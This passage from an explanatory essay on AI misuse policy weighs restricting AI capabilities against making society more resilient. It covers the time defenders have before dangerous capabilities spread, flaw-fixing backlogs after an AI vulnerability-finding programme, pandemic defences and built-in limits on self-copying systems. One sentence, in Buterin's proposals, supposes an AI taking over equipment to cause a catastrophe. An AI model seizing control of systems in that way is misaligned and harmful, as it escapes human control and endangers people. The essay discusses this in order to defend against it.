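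Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan make a more practical case against restrictions in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, and relies on emergency or executive powers. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

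Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear non-proliferation was enormously expensive but at least partly enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to stop the spread of AI capabilities would therefore have to keep adding controls. It might start with export limits on chips, which they consider modest, then require licenses for models, ban open weights and restrict access even to hosted models. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

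The two sides agree more than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time, and they support better screening of DNA orders. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that non-proliferation only gains time. They disagree mostly about how much time it can gain and how much freedom people would lose as a result.

Open models are only a few months behind the frontier, partly because some companies choose to publish them. If every developer near the frontier withheld its dangerous models, everyone else would have to steal one or wait for training to become cheaper. If training costs fell threefold each year, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after a little over four years. That delay is far longer than a few months, but a theft or one company's decision to publish would end it. The companies that would have to withhold their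 models are in both the United States and China, so neither government could secure the delay alone.

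## Making the world harder to harm

Protecting targets still helps when someone gets a dangerous model despite restrictions on access. A hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a hosted model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Nielsen points out that the destructive power of a technology depends on the world around it. Fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighters and fire laws.

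Such protection does not have to reach every user, but attackers look for targets that lack it. How much these unprotected targets matter depends on the kind of harm.

Partial protection can be enough to stop a contagious disease from spreading widely. Suppose each infected person would infect three others on average. If cleaner indoor air prevents a third of those infections, and 60 per cent of infected people isolate early enough to infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. People who take no precautions benefit too, because fewer people around them are infectious.

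Systems that everybody depends on need much better protection. If attackers try 1,000 essential sites and each has a 99 per cent chance of holding out, about ten will fail. If every site also has a backup with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any site loses both. But backups that run the same software as the main systems may share their flaws and fail with them, in which case about ten sites would still go down.

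### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. It describes five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm and remedying the damage.

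One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a country's electricity supply. To avoid the attack, governments could agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders before they act. To defend against it, electricity companies could use AI to find and repair flaws in their systems, and warn one another about attacks. To remedy the damage, hospitals could keep backup power, engineers could practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes could spread the cost.

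The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose 20 groups a year would attempt an attack, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and each successful attack would black out a region for ten days. The expected total is 20 days of blackout a year. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success and the length of each blackout would reduce the total to 2.5 days, one-eighth as much.

Remedies have worked against a real attack of this kind. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A more automated grid might take longer to recover if its operators no longer had manual controls. Remedies are much weaker against a deadly pathogen because they can't bring back the dead, so protection has to come mostly from avoidance and defence.

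Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares adapting to AI with improving road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept rising, because of changes such as seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging but makes adapting to AI look too easy. Each crash killed only a few people, and engineers and governments could learn from thousands of crashes every year for decades, which they could not do with pandemics.

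### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the argument for restricting AI but rejects the conclusion that keeping dangerous models from spreading is the only answer.

Toner's reason is that a policy can aim either at the most advanced models or at a fixed level of ability. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because training them takes ever larger numbers of chips. But the ability to help a beginner make smallpox is a fixed level, and reaching it gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, so controls become both more intrusive and less effective. At first inspectors only have to watch enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

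Toner proposes making better use of the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the staff of electricity and water companies, develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and plan for recovery.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, which Toner supports for limited periods, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities before any model has them. Forecasts could add more time. If open models trail by five months and researchers forecast a capability a year ahead, defenders have 17 months to prepare. Hacking ability is easier to forecast than most dangers because it has followed a measurable trend, but recent models have improved faster than that trend, so a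 forecast based on it would have come too late.

Defenders can also lose the buffer of time they have to prepare. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would give defenders no more notice than attackers.

### How long defences take

The current buffer for hacking is about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report this gap between Claude Mythos Preview and the open-weight GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the open-weight model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

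Some defences fit within five months, but many do not.

| Defence | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Repairing a serious software flaw, under Anthropic's new deadline | 30 days |
| Developing the first approved Covid-19 vaccine, from the virus's published sequence to approval | 326 days |
| Obtaining a new large power transformer | 2 to 4 years |
| Bringing the EU's security law for connected devices into full effect | 3 years |
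| Replacing half of all old devices, if owners replace a tenth each year | 6.6 years |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). When Anthropic reports a flaw to a software maker, it normally keeps the details private for up to 90 days so the maker can fix it. From January 2027 it will wait only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws.

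The longer a flaw goes unrepaired, the more likely someone else is to find it. If other people have a 2 per cent chance each day of finding a given flaw, the chance that none of them has found it is 55 per cent after 30 days, but only 16 per cent after 90. The shorter deadline puts more pressure on software makers, and it exposes users whose supplier misses it. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for flaws that nobody can repair so quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, so some of the most important systems will stay vulnerable the longest.

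Vaccine developers cannot finish a vaccine against a new virus until they have its genetic sequence. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut the time from sequence to vaccine to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in that period, enough for one case to become more cases than there are people in the world. If masks, clean air and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow only 32-fold. Even a fast vaccine therefore depends on having such defences ready before the outbreak.

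Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability arrived every five months and each took a year to prepare for, defenders would be working on two or three at once. A well-run software company can repair its own products in five months, but replacing equipment or starting a vaccine programme from nothing takes far longer.

### What defenders did with five months

In April 2026, Anthropic set out to give selected defenders a head start by sharing Mythos Preview with them through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

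Repairs are harder to count, and the 217 fixes that VulnCheck found in Anthropic's public list understate them. Cornelißen (2026), in the German analysis *Glasswing*, compared that count with Anthropic's own totals and found that open-source developers had published fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12 per cent. Neither figure includes repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. But the totals date from 2 November, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, so for most of the reported open-source flaws, the buffer had ended before a fix existed.

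Anthropic's AI models found possible software flaws faster than people could check them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the models found over 29,000 in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new.

Anthropic now offers to scan open-source projects for free and, if they agree, sends them reports that no person has checked. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the projects, many of which depend on volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to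 assess nine. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and has consistently criticized Glasswing, but these figures fit Anthropic's own account of the bottleneck.

Verifying every flaw before reporting it seems to lead to more repairs per report. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning project that does this, says developers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. These developers may be more responsive than average, and nobody could check tens of thousands of findings this way without many more experts.

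AI could also write the repairs, but the results so far are poor. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six serious flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't break the program's intended behavior. Few repairs passed. Some blocked only part of the problem, and others satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Stronger models have appeared since, so the success rate has probably risen, but six flaws are too few to predict by how much.

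An organization can repair flaws faster in systems it controls. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's count of repairs to its own systems, which is about 29 times the number of fixes by outside developers. The comparison is rough, because an internal issue may be much less serious than a flaw in software that millions of people use. But it suggests that a lack of control over software and a lack of staff limit repairs more than difficulty in finding flaws does. Small electricity and water companies often have neither large security teams nor control over their suppliers' software. Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026) describes a new programme that gives defenders of industrial systems access to Claude through 11 firms.

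### Devices, air and stockpiles

Cheap connected devices are an obvious target for a self-copying program. Since April 2024, British law has banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum period. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to provide updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Neither law removes the old devices already in people's homes.

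Health agencies already look for pathogens in sewage. In 2022, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. No one in London is known to have been paralysed. That success depended on looking for a known virus that already had a vaccine. To find an engineered virus, laboratories may have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search for anything unusual. If infections double every three days, finding the virus when one person in 10,000 has it, instead of one in 1,000, gives health agencies about ten more days to respond.

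Cleaner indoor air works against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, lamps emitting far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, cut live airborne bacteria by more than 90 per cent. Results from occupied buildings are less impressive. A trial of more conventional ultraviolet lamps in four Australian care homes found no clear effect on its main measure, but about 12 per cent fewer respiratory infections a week on another. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, a 12 per cent cut lowers that to about 1.3, and the outbreak still grows. Lamps only protect people in the rooms where they are installed, so stopping the outbreak would require much more widespread air cleaning, or combining it with masks and isolation.

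Stockpiled respirators would help against more unknown threats than a stockpiled vaccine, because they protect against almost anything people breathe in. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for everyone in the country, but it would be no use against most other viruses. In early 2020, however, the American stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require in a year. Reusable respirators would make a larger reserve affordable. If they cost $30 each, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Those workers could keep power, water and food supplies running while others stayed at home.

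### Two cases for resilience

In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most protection against misuse has to lie outside the model, because whether a task is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email will go to customers or be used to steal a password. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect the recipient without relying on the model to detect misuse.

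They also think that defences of this kind hold up better when something unexpected happens. A single leak defeats a policy that depends on a few companies keeping a model secret, but it does much less damage if thousands of organizations have strengthened their own systems. Many of their recommendations, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers, would be useful however AI develops. They admit that one recommendation, encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

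The best objection to this case comes from the essay itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions take decades to absorb new technology and are slowest where mistakes could kill people. Hospitals and power grids fit that description and are among the targets most in need of protection, while criminals can try new tools without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor also think automated bug-finding favours defenders, but that depends on someone fixing the bugs, and the backlog of 2026 counts against their view. Slow defenders have managed so far, however, as there has been no catastrophic wave of attacks since GLM-5.3's release.

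Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants inventors and investors to favour technologies that protect people. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Bostrom had earlier proposed *differential technological development*, a similar principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin puts more weight on defences that do not give power to a central authority, since that authority may itself be dangerous.

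Buterin illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day of its identification. Only about 60 per cent of people wear masks when a tester finds the virus and stay at home if they are infected, but that is enough to end an outbreak that might otherwise have been five times worse than Covid-19.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that half a century would be enough to build all this, but advanced AI may arrive within a few years. He responds with two further proposals. The first would make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it in advance. The second would make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop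 working unless three international bodies reauthorised them every week.

This emergency brake would gain time, but it is a restriction, much like the chips requiring regular authorization in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan. It also would not cover consumer hardware, so it would not stop a dangerous model already running on home computers.

Another problem, which Nielsen raises, is that markets tend to provide too little safety, because the people who pay for it receive only part of the benefit. Neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to fix this. Suppose clean air in an office costs $100 per worker, saves the employer $30 in sick leave and saves everyone else $200 by reducing infections. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but the employer loses $70. A subsidy could cover that loss, or a building rule could require clean air. Nielsen suggests a tax on technologies that endanger other people.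 Governments have long used such measures, so the shortage of money looks easier to solve than the shortage of time.

### Limits built into replicators

Designers can make a self-copying system easier to stop. In von Neumann's design, every machine carries a full description of itself. In the 1990s the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle proposed a *broadcast architecture*, in which the machines carry no such description and a central computer sends them each instruction as they work. If the operator turns off the transmitter, the machines stop making copies.

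The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, included similar ideas in guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop. The guidelines say that artificial replicators should not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. A designer can ensure this by making the replicators depend on a fuel or part that does not exist in nature. The guidelines also recommend protecting a replicator's instructions against copying errors, so that damaged instructions fail instead of producing a machine with new abilities.

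Biologists have applied such limits to living things since the 1970s. American guidelines for research with altered DNA define a class of weakened microbes in which no more than one cell in a hundred million may survive outside the laboratory or pass the DNA to another organism. One early strain of bacteria needed a chemical that is not available in the human gut.

A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain a trillion cells, so at the standard's limit of one escapee in a hundred million, 10,000 could escape if all of it spilled. In 2015, two research teams altered *E. coli* bacteria to depend on artificial amino acids and found no escapees among 100 billion or more cells, which is far better than the standard requires. But even an escape rate of one in a trillion, too low for those experiments to detect, would mean 100,000 escapees from a 100,000-litre industrial tank.

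These limits protect against accidents by builders who adopt them. Someone who wants a replicator to spread will leave them out, and a careless builder may not bother. Even a limit that works in the original can disappear from later versions. The WannaCry worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address, and new infections fell sharply. Within days, other researchers found altered versions that skipped the check.
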